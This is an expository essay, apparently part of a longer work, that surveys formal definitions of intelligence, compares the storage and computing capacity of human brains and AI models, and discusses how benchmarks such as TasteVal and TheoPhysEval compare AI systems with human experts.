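These measures also fit how people use the word "intelligence". Humans are the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts, so someone who asks whether a machine is generally intelligent usually wants to know whether it can do what people can do. A human standard tests that directly, but it doesn't count anything beyond the human level, so it can't measure how much better than people a mind could be or how far people are from their own limit. Measuring those requires a score whose maximum doesn't depend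 on how people perform, which formal definitions of intelligence for any agent are meant to provide.

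## Definitions of intelligence that apply to any agent

Some researchers have defined intelligence without referring to humans, so that a person, a fly and a chess program can all be scored on the same scale. A brain has finitely many policies, so under fixed conditions its score on any such scale has a maximum. That maximum depends on the definition, and the brain's capacity in bits is usually little help in finding it.

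### Success in every possible environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), the best-known proposal, defines intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Each turn, the agent acts and the environment responds with an observation and a reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each turn and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the agent can do no better than always guessing "one", which is right half the time. An environment can be any game of this kind that a computer could simulate, as long as the total reward never exceeds 1.

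An agent's intelligence is then

the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × V

where V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the environment's description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that simulates it. A string of a trillion zeros has a short description, because a brief program can print it. A trillion random coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list of results.

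There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter weight them using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, followed by 58. Because simpler environments count more, agents that expect the simpler pattern usually score higher.

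On this scale, the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue fails at nearly all the others. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher.

A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the top score. At every turn, it considers all the environments that fit what it has seen, weights them by 2^(−K), and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out K for every environment. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no policy a computer can carry out reaches the top score. A computer could in principle simulate a finite brain, so every human brain falls short of the top score.

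However, the shortfall could be tiny. Leike and Hutter also prove that computable policies can get arbitrarily close to the top score by memorising what AIXI would do in the first n turns, for large enough n. If an agent receives one bit and answers with one bit each turn, this takes 2^n − 1 stored answers, one for every sequence of inputs it might have received. A structural capacity of 10^15 bits can store the answers for 49 turns.

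How much those 49 turns contribute to the score depends on how it weights later rewards. Leike and Hutter's version allows later rewards to count for less. If each turn counts half as much as the one before, everything after turn 49 makes up about 2 × 10^-15 of the total, and the memoriser scores practically the same as AIXI. If each turn counts only 1% less than the one before, 61% of the total comes after the stored answers run out. The same capacity therefore guarantees a nearly perfect score in the first case but little in the second. In either case, no one has a general method for working out which answers to store.

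Legg and Hutter don't know how real people would score. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for handling signals from the senses, and they wonder whether some learning programs might beat people overall. They suggest estimating scores by testing agents in a large random sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that building such a test is not straightforward, because a computer can only approach the true score gradually. Even a good test would measure only the people who took it, so it wouldn't show the best that a human brain could do.

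### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter have to choose a reference machine, the computer on which they measure K. Switching machines changes K by no more than the length of a program that translates between them. This change matters little when K is in the billions, but the weights are powers of two, so a difference of 10 bits in K changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

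Suppose there are only two environments, A and B, and two agents, P and Q. On one machine, K is 2 for A and 4 for B, so the weights are 1/4 and 1/16. On the other machine, K is 4 for A and 2 for B.

| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score if A is simpler | Score if B is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2375 | 0.106 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.225 |

P's score on the first machine, for example, is 0.9/4 + 0.2/16 = 0.2375. P is more intelligent on the first machine and Q on the second, although neither has changed its behaviour. If a brain could follow only these two policies, its ceiling would be 0.2375 on the first machine, which it would reach by following P, and 0.225 on the second, which it would reach by following Q.

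Leike and Hutter show that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. They imagine an environment in which one first action earns the full reward forever and any other earns nothing. They choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, which amounts to making all other programs about 10 bits longer. If the original AIXI makes the wrong first choice, it scores at most 0.001, while any agent that makes the right one scores at least 0.999. They use a similar method to show that any computable policy, including doing nothing, can come within any chosen margin of the top score on some reference machine.

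Learning does not always correct the problem, because AIXI may never try the action that would show it was wrong. If its reference machine makes it nearly certain that leaving some routine means never earning any reward again, it will keep to the routine as long as the routine earns a little. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) likewise reports that with a badly chosen starting belief, AIXI may never learn to act optimally. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the choice of machine matters much less for pure prediction, where it changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant.

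Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change how agents rank. They suggested using a simple machine, and expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Hibbard (2008) argued that some such restriction is necessary for the measure to be unbiased. However, it is difficult to decide what counts as simple. Markus Müller looked for a natural machine by studying how easily different machines can simulate one another, but found that his method could not identify one. Requiring a short translation to some standard machine still leaves the standard to be chosen.

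Leike and Hutter's machines are very contrived, and few people would choose one in good faith. But a difference of only two bits in each environment reversed the ranking of P and Q, and no one has proved that all reasonable machines would rank capable agents in the same order. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects using Occam's razor to set the weights. Simplicity may well be a good guide to which explanation is true, but it is less obvious that success in a simple environment should count for more.

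The definition remains influential. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, still uses it as a continuous scale that ends at AIXI. The definition describes well what greater intelligence would involve, but the human ceiling it gives differs for each reference machine, and no one can calculate any of these ceilings.

### Efficiency in learning

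François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, thinks that a measure of skill misses the point, because a developer can give a system any skill by supplying enough knowledge or training. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

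and the score is the average over a chosen set of tasks.

- **Value** is how much the person who sets the test cares about the task.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of a good solution that a learner could not get from its starting knowledge and the best solution to the training examples.
- **Priors** are the share of the solution that the learner already has at the start.
- **Experience** is the relevant new information it receives while learning, as a share of the length of the solution.

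Suppose two learners start with priors of 0.1 and reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.4. The first needs experience of 0.4 and the second needs 0.1. If value and skill are both 1, the first scores 0.4/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8 and the second scores 0.4/(0.1 + 0.1) = 2, so the second is 2.5 times as intelligent on this task.

A limit on storage hardly affects this score. A brain must have room for the solution, but a million-bit solution would take up only a billionth of a 10^15-bit capacity, and any space left over adds nothing to the score. Innate knowledge of the task lowers the score. Throughput does not matter directly, because the formula depends on how much information a learner needs, not how long it takes to arrive.

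The formula also has no maximum, since the ratio grows without limit as priors and experience shrink towards zero. To calculate a human ceiling, researchers would need a fixed set of tasks, with a value and a required level of skill for each, and a list of what people know at birth. Chollet proposes basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and geometry, but says that psychologists have not settled the exact list. Most importantly, researchers would need to know the least experience from which any human brain could learn each task. That depends on the brain's learning rule, which neuroscientists only partly understand.

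The choice of tasks would make a large difference. Chollet describes experiments in which people looked for routes through a set of points. They were nearly perfect at finding the shortest route when there were few points, but at finding the longest route they did worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. He attributes the difference to abilities that evolved for navigation. He also sees no reason in principle to assume that human efficiency is an upper bound for other systems.

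*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that the ARC puzzles may measure a talent for one kind of puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy on these puzzles differ more than a thousandfold in cost efficiency, and takes this as support for Chollet's approach. But his formula counts information, not money or computing time, so a system could be very cheap to run and still score badly.

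### Hitting a small target

Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure, optimisation power, ignores how an agent learns or works and looks only at what it achieves. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he ranks all possible outcomes by how much the agent wants them and calculates

log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the one achieved)

An agent that reaches one of the best million outcomes out of a trillion has reached the top millionth, which is about 20 bits. If some outcomes are more likely than others, the measure uses probabilities instead of counts.

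An agent's maximum score is the logarithm of the number of outcomes, so it depends on which outcomes are counted. An agent that achieves the best of 1,024 outcomes scores 10 bits. Counting another 1,024 worse outcomes raises its score to 11 bits, even though the agent did nothing differently.

These bits are also unrelated to bits of storage. A commenter in the discussion of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines writing ten million binary digits so that no two adjacent digits are the same. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits, yet a one-line program can do it. Writing ten million digits that make a pleasant song when played as a music file counts as fewer bits, because far more strings qualify, but it is much harder for people.

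Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for someone who could only try strings at random, and that it seems easy because people see the pattern at once. That is true, but it means the number of bits measures the size of the target, not the intelligence needed to hit it. Another commenter imagines a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous bank account. He can now achieve far more than Einstein, but no one would call him more intelligent.

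*Towards Measures of Optimisation* reviews later versions that include what would probably have happened without the agent. This stops an agent from getting credit for outcomes that were likely anyway, but the bank account still counts. Yudkowsky called intelligence "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means achieving unlikely goals in many areas with few resources, rather than raw optimisation power alone. Estimating the human upper limit would require a list of areas and a way to measure the resources used, and he didn't provide either.

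### Matching every competitor in the long run

Warren Smith paired a definition of intelligence with an estimate of how much information it takes to specify a human mind. *Mathematical definition of "intelligence" (abbreviated version)* (Smith, 2006) describes tests in which one program sets an endless series of problems and another scores the answers. The scoring program must be able to check answers quickly, as it could for "find a factor of 9,797". One agent is more intelligent than another if, in the long run, it scores at least as well on every test and better on some.

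Smith proved that a single program can eventually do about as well as any competing program on every such test. It works as follows.

1. It goes through all possible programs, from the shortest to longer and longer ones.
2. It checks how each would have scored on the problems so far.
3. It spends half its time answering problems with the best program found so far and the other half searching for a better one.

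If the competitor is ℓ bits long, the search takes about 2^ℓ steps. Smith argues that no method can avoid this in the worst case, because a method that avoided it could also break standard encryption.

In his companion paper, Smith estimated the length of the "blueprint" that gives a brain human intelligence. He reasoned that genes affect growth through a network of chemical reactions in the cell, so the description of this network limits how much information gets through. The network has about 33,000 chemicals if different versions of the same gene product are counted as one, and about 415,000 if they are counted separately. Specifying which chemicals affect which, how strongly, and in what starting amounts takes 2.4 million or 32 million bits, respectively. Smith kept only 2% of this, because humans and chimpanzees share about 98% of their DNA. The result was 6 or 81 kilobytes, which could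 be off by a factor of four either way.

His figures seem to contain a small mistake, because they match his formula only if he used natural logarithms instead of base-2 ones. Correcting this gives about 7 or 91 kilobytes, well within his margin. The 2% is a bigger weakness because it covers only what distinguishes humans from chimpanzees, so someone using the blueprint would also need the information that the two species share.

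Even if the estimate is right, it is not a limit on performance, because Smith's universal program is also very short and in the long run equals or beats every competitor. But that program is far too slow. Finding a 6-kilobyte program by trying them all would take about 10^14,800 steps, and a person lives for only a few billion seconds. The universal program also needs more and more memory as it runs, which a brain cannot provide. Smith conjectures that human intelligence works on the same principle, but people would need a much faster way to search, and his theorem does not establish how good the results of a faster search would be.

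Legg and Hutter object that Smith's definition is incomplete because he leaves other researchers to invent the tests. They also object to limiting the problems to ones a computer can solve quickly, because an agent that could solve harder ones would surely be more intelligent. However, the version of the definition described here requires only that answers be quick to check. The first objection matters more, since a person's highest possible score after a lifetime depends on the tests.

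### When all problems count equally

Counting every possible problem equally does not avoid the need to choose weights or tests, because it cannot distinguish one method from another. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, states that any two search methods do equally well when their results are averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Similar theorems apply to learning.

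The two-bit device that either copies or inverts its input is a simple example. When copying and inverting are equally likely to be correct, all four of its policies score 0.5. Legg and Hutter give another example, in which a man points to twenty $10 notes, one after another, and asks "Yes or no?" each time. Anyone who answers "yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible person is answering "yes", but this time the man shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent person who hasn't noticed the pattern might answer "no" and survive. If worlds in which patterns suddenly reverse count as much as worlds in which they continue, learning from experience gives no advantage.

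Under equal weights, the human ceiling would equal the score of random guessing. The theorem has this effect only when the weights are equal. If copying is correct three times as often as inverting, the device can score 0.75 by always copying. Legg and Hutter's weights are also unequal, so the usual versions of the theorem do not apply to their measure. However, Hibbard proved a similar result for a simplified version with finitely many states. Chollet draws the more useful lesson that a learner must make assumptions about the world, and that good assumptions for one set of problems are bad for another. The real universe has regular laws, so people can do far better than chance.

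### Whether correlated abilities make a definition unnecessary

Psychologists might reply that no one needs to choose among these definitions. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor called g summarises this tendency. If every broad test ranks people in nearly the same order, the choice of test matters little.

This reply works for comparing ordinary people, but it does not help to find an upper limit. Chollet compares g to physical fitness. People who run fast also tend to be better than average at swimming and sit-ups, so one could calculate a general factor for fitness. That factor would not show the fastest possible time for 100 metres, or that the human body suits every environment. Even the fittest person could not survive on Venus. Intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can do, so they cannot detect a similar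 limit on the mind.

Even when two abilities go together in most people, the people who are best at one can differ from those who are best at the other. The best sprinters are not the best marathon runners, because the two events require different bodies and training. S.F. learned to remember 79 digits, but his memory for letters stayed ordinary. The brain settings that give the highest score in mathematics may therefore differ from those that give the highest score in music or chess. If so, which human brain is best depends on how much weight is given to each ability.

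### What each definition allows

Arle argued in 2025 that intelligence has an upper limit. Some limits apply to every agent, whatever it is made of. Raye's example in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* is forecasting chaotic systems such as the weather, where the measurement precision needed grows exponentially with the number of days forecast. Limits like this lower the best score any agent could get at forecasting, but they don't show how close a human brain could come to that score.

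| Definition | What the brain's capacity limits | Can anyone calculate the human ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of access to memory (Cochrane and colleagues) | The score itself | Roughly, but the score ignores how well the brain uses its memories |
| IQ | Nothing directly, since IQ is a rank | No |
| Success in all environments (Legg and Hutter) | The number of possible policies | No, and it would differ between reference machines |
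| Efficiency in learning (Chollet) | The size of the solutions a person can learn | No, because the least experience a brain needs is unknown |
| Optimisation power (Yudkowsky) | Very little, since a short program can hit a tiny target | Only for a fixed list of outcomes, if the best one a person can reach is known |
| Long-run score on every test (Smith) | Which programs a brain can run | No, because the tests are unspecified |
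| Average over all problems, equally weighted | Nothing | Yes, it equals random guessing |

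## Comparing the capacity of brains and AI systems

Under most definitions of intelligence, nobody can calculate the upper limit of human performance, so people often compare the hardware of brains and AI systems. Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks, in which simple units pass numbers to one another through connections of varying strength. A parameter is a number that training adjusts, usually the strength of one connection, so writers often compare parameters with synapses. *Hostages* (2026) puts the largest networks at 10^11 to 10^12 parameters and the brain at 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. The brain is at least a hundred times larger by this count, but a synapse and a parameter may hold different amounts of information.

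A comparison therefore needs a common unit, and units are easy to mix up. Bartol and colleagues found that each synapse has 26 distinguishable states, which is 4.7 bits. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* cites them but reports the figure as about 4.7 states.

### Bits per parameter

Computers often store a parameter in 16 bits. As with synapses, this is only the structural capacity, and training may not be able to use all of it. Researchers measure how much a network can learn and recall by training it on synthetic data whose information content they know exactly.

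Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented biographies of up to 20 million people. Each person had a random birth date (67,200 possibilities), birth city (200), university (300), major (100) and employer (263). These attributes come to

log₂ 67,200 + log₂ 200 + log₂ 300 + log₂ 100 + log₂ 263 ≈ 47 bits

plus a few bits for the name. The biographies also gave the city where the person worked, but the employer determined it, so it added nothing. Allen-Zhu and Li wrote the facts out as ordinary sentences and trained language models, networks that learn to predict text, on the result. From how accurately a model predicted the facts, they calculated the fewest bits it must have stored.

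Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore hold the details of about four million people. The models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach this level, and stored only 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits after training did not reduce this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless, models exposed to each useful fact 100 times stored 20 times less useful knowledge. Marking the useful passages with a special label reduced the loss to a factor of two.

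*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random strings instead of facts. Each string had 64 tokens, the units in which a language model processes text. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits, and the whole string carried 704 bits. No part of a random string helps to predict the rest, so a model can predict it only from memory. Suppose a trained model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2. Recording that token with the help of the model's predictions then takes only 1 bit, so the model must have stored the other 10 bits.

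Morris and colleagues trained small models on more and more strings and added up the stored bits. The total rose to a plateau, which for a model with 6.86 million parameters was about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 complete strings. Overall, they estimated a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra precision went unused. They treat these measurements as lower bounds because training may not find the best settings.

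The figure also depends on the task and the type of network. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which another family of small networks, trained to memorise random labels, stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter. A range of 0.8 to 4 bits per parameter is safer than any single value.

### Which has more storage

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 10^12 parameters would hold 3.6 × 10^12 bits, or 450 gigabytes. This is a long extrapolation, since the models in the random-string experiment had at most 20 million parameters, 50,000 times fewer. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take around 10^12 parameters and 100 passes through the data.

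Whether the brain has more capacity than the model depends on which estimate of the brain is used. The brain's structural capacity, about 10^15 bits, is nearly 300 times the model's 3.6 × 10^12 bits. But Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers, about 10^9 bits, is 3,600 times smaller than the model's capacity.

Neither comparison is fair, because 3.6 bits per parameter is a retrievable capacity and the two figures for the brain are not. The table compares each kind of capacity in brains with the same kind in AI systems.

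| Kind of capacity | Model with 10^12 parameters, in bits | Human brain, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1.6 × 10^13, at 16 bits per parameter | about 10^15 |
| Retrievable | 0.8 to 4 × 10^12 | 10^13 to 2 × 10^14, a guess |
| Functional memory content | unmeasured, probably well above 10^9 | about 10^9 |

The brain is ahead in the first two rows, although its lead in the second could be as small as a factor of 2.5. The model is probably ahead in the third row. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would take up about 0.4% of the model's capacity. No one has measured how much of this material a large model knows, but the best ones can answer questions in far more fields than any one person.

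The order reverses because models take in much more text. *Hostages* estimates that developers train the largest models on about 10^13 words or tokens, while a person encounters 10^8 to 10^9 words by adulthood. At about 5 bits per word, the model's training text contains 5 × 10^13 bits, some 14 times what the model can hold. The person's words contain at most 5 × 10^9 bits, or 1/200,000 of the brain's structural capacity. A person also learns from sights, sounds and actions, but even a century at 10 bits per second would fill only a tiny part of that capacity.

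Limited storage may help a model generalise. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text instead of random strings, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, and only then began to predict unfamiliar text better. One theory is that a full network has to store what many passages have in common because it cannot store each one separately. This is unlikely to be the main reason people generalise, because they do so while they still have unused storage. The theory could still apply to people if the brain's learning rule can use far less capacity than its synapses suggest.

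### How much computing it takes to match a brain

Researchers usually compare processing in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers written as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. Computer speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Brains don't do arithmetic in this form, so researchers ask how many FLOP/s a computer would need to perform the same tasks as a brain.

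Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate the computational power needed to match the human brain.

1. **The mechanistic method** adds up the computing needed to model the brain's neurons and synapses in enough detail to reproduce its performance.
2. **The functional method** takes a part of the brain whose job artificial systems can already approximate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up from the computing those systems use.
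3. **The limit method** combines the brain's energy use with Landauer's minimum cost for erasing a bit.
4. **The communication method** starts from how much information the brain's parts send to one another.

Carlsmith relies mostly on the mechanistic method, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He gives the functional method less weight because it is unclear what the visual cortex computes and whether the rest of the brain resembles the retina. He discusses the communication method only briefly and has not checked its estimates. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and puts the chance that this needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. He stresses that he is not a neuroscientist, that little of the evidence is conclusive, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards lower figures.

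*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses a different value, 10^16 FLOP/s, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. It treats this value as a rough unit of measurement and does not claim that this much computing would reproduce a mind. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, considers measuring future AI populations by counting computations, but notes that this requires some idea of what different totals mean.

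Carlsmith estimates that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough, given the right software, to do what brains already do. This is not the minimum computing required, since a cleverer program might need much less. It is also not an upper limit on brain performance, since a brain with better-chosen synaptic strengths might achieve more with the same neurons. Estimates of a brain's capacity also depend heavily on the task. Someone who takes a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers performs one-sixtieth of a FLOP per second, if only that multiplication is counted.

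Computers had already reached Carlsmith's central figure when he wrote. A single V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000, could do about 10^14 FLOP/s, so ten of them had enough raw speed. The Fugaku supercomputer could do 4 × 10^17, above the top of his range. Yet no AI system in 2020 could match people across most of what people do. Carlsmith had warned that raw speed might not be enough, because a computer also needs enough memory, fast enough access to it, and software that may be very hard to create.

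### The complexity of a single neuron

The mechanistic estimate depends on how much computation each neuron does. One version assumes that 10^14 to 10^15 synapses each receive 0.1 to 1 pulses a second, and that modelling the effect of each pulse takes 1 to 100 FLOP. Multiplying the low values gives 10^13 FLOP/s and multiplying the high values gives 10^17, the two ends of Carlsmith's range. The true figure could be higher, because a neuron may do more than add up its inputs.

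In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex. Predicting the cell's output from its inputs, millisecond by millisecond, took a network with five to eight layers. This depth was necessary mainly because of the NMDA receptor, a protein that lets nearby inputs on a dendrite strengthen one another's effect. When they removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

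If every cortical neuron needs a network like this, the total is very large. A network with a million parameters, running 1,000 times a second, does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter each time. For 16 billion cortical neurons, that comes to

2 × 10^6 × 1,000 × 1.6 × 10^10 ≈ 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s

or 300 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

In 2023, Aaron Spieler and colleagues designed an artificial neuron with several internal memories that fade at different speeds. It matched the same simulated cell with fewer than 10,000 parameters, whereas the earlier network had needed millions. By the same calculation, the cortex would need at most about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, only three times the top of the range.

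The simulated cell was the same in both cases, so the first figure mostly reflected a poor choice of network to imitate it. Any such network shows only that a certain amount of computing is enough, and a better design might need less. A machine could also match the brain's performance without reproducing the timing of every pulse. The result is good evidence that a neuron does more than one artificial unit, but it doesn't justify raising Carlsmith's central estimate by several powers of ten.

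### Why equal capacity does not mean equal performance

Suppose a computer had exactly the brain's storage and processing speed. Its performance would still depend on what it had learned and how.

*Hostages* estimates that the largest models train on 10,000 to 100,000 times as many words as a person encounters by adulthood. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also needed 1,000 exposures to each fact to fill their capacity, while people often remember something after encountering it once. This suggests that people learn much more efficiently, which would give them a high score under Chollet's definition of intelligence. But the ratio exaggerates the difference, because a large model learns many more languages and fields than a person does, and the person starts with a brain shaped by evolution and also learns from the physical world.

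Training also takes more computing than a human upbringing, if Carlsmith's estimate is roughly right. Eighteen years at 10^15 FLOP/s is about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP. A model near that limit would have used nearly 180 times as much computing as the upbringing. Across Carlsmith's range, the ratio runs from 2 to 18,000. The energy gap is easier to establish. A 20-watt brain uses about 3.2 megawatt-hours in 18 years. A one-megawatt computer would use that much in just over three hours, and *Hostages* describes training runs that draw megawatts for months.

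AI provides direct evidence that algorithms matter too. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and has access to training figures that outsiders can only estimate. Some 2026 Claude models that used less than 10^26 FLOP were among the most capable in the world when they appeared. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

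It is difficult to say exactly how much of the progress came from algorithms. The research group Epoch AI counts it as a software improvement when models reach the same capability with less training computation. But the gain from a new algorithm can depend on how much computation is used. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design makes a training run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. Developers would gain little from such a design without enough hardware for the larger run, so the improvement can't be attributed to the algorithm or the hardware alone.

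Kaplan's evidence shows that the amount of computing is a poor guide to performance even among similar machines, and brains differ from those machines much more than the machines differ from one another. Because the evidence is about training, it doesn't show how much better a finished network of fixed size could become. Brains also have less freedom to improve through better training. A developer can replace a model's learning algorithm and retrain the model from scratch, but a person can't replace the brain's learning rule and can change only their methods of learning, as S.F. did when he turned digits into running times.

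## What it means for an AI system to pass the human ceiling

AI systems already outperform every person at many tasks. This passes the record, the lowest of the four human ceilings, but someone with better training, different genes or better-set synapses might still beat the AI. Showing that no human brain could requires knowing the best result a brain could achieve at the task.

### Tasks with a known limit

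Some games have a proven best result. Noughts and crosses is a draw if neither player makes a mistake, and an ordinary adult can learn to play it perfectly, so no machine, however intelligent, could beat them. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer's group proved by computer that draughts is also a draw with perfect play. People can come close to playing draughts perfectly. In 1994 the champion Marion Tinsley drew all six games against Schaeffer's program, Chinook, before illness made him withdraw.

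Even in a solved game, one perfect player can be better than another if we change how we score them. Two players who never lose get the same results against a perfect opponent, but one may set more traps and win more often against ordinary opponents.

In other tasks, noise in human ratings limits the achievable score. *TasteBench* (2026) tests how well AI can predict which of two food products tasters will rate higher. Random guessing would score 50%. The median taster agreed with the average of the other tasters on 65% of pairs, and the best AI model scored 66.1%. Because tasters differ so much, the highest score anyone could expect is about 82.5%. The model therefore beat the median taster but covered only about half the distance from guessing to the limit.

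The brain's physical limits set a ceiling on tasks scored by speed or storage. A reaction to light has to cross several synapses, at about 2 milliseconds each, so nobody could react to a flash within 1 millisecond, but an electronic sensor can. A one-terabyte drive stores 250 times as much as a person could take in at 10 bits per second over a century without sleep. In these cases, machines have almost certainly passed what any brain could do. But in scientific research, no one knows the best possible result or the best a human brain could achieve.

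### Beating the best person tested

A machine that could repeat 40 digits would have beaten S.F.'s performance after six months of practice, but not S.F.'s performance after eighteen. Human records in board games were not ceilings either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people played better after exposure to programs that surpassed the best human players.

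Tests of AI usually draw on far fewer people than a world record does. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments in AI research. Its eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning language models. In each task, the model or a human expert describes an experiment, a separate AI coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model or expert then designs the next one. Models and experts use the same coding agent, so programming skill should make little difference. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip for training AI.

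Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They paid each expert to read about the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

The main score compares the amount of computing that people and models need to reach the same result. If the best expert takes 40 hours and a model takes 20, the model scores 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

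This is good evidence that the model can beat the best of a few well-qualified people. But 24 experts on eight tasks is only about three per task. If results follow a bell curve, the best of three attempts is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above it, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above it. A bigger study would therefore set a harder baseline, but it still wouldn't find the human ceiling, because a bell curve has no upper limit and the best result keeps rising as more people take part. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks in which the best achievable score is far above expert performance, but nobody knows how much of that gap a better-trained person could close.

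The choice of score also affects how quickly AI seems to be pulling ahead. The best models' scores have doubled about every 3 months since December 2025 when measured by the computing needed to reach a given result, but only every 14.6 months when measured by how good their final results are.

Test conditions also matter. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That is below the experts' score, but the experts had seen the rule and might have done worse without it. With only four tasks, the drop could also be due to chance. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best experts checked more carefully than the models whether a small improvement was luck. Neither the experts nor the models submitted anything with a component new to the research literature, so the test provides little evidence about the limits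 of invention.

Researchers can also measure AI performance in human working time. The research group METR rates models by how long the hardest programming tasks they can manage would take a person (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set. This unit can describe performance well beyond what people do in an hour or a day, but it is meaningless for a task that no person could ever finish.

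For many decisions, the recorded human level is the right comparison. A company deciding whether an AI model or a person should plan its experiments needs to know how the model compares with people it could hire. The theoretical limit of the human brain doesn't help with that choice, because nobody has ever had a brain that reaches it.

### When people write the answer key

Tests can also underrate AI if the people who write the answer key make mistakes. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Most contributors changed a calculation from one of their recent papers so that nobody could look up or guess the answer. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less without AI, but experts in neighbouring fields would need much longer. The answers were numbers, so a computer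 could grade them.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web access, at an average cost of $2.33, and 46 without it. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 in both conditions. Each system ran only once under each condition, so differences of a few problems could be due to chance.

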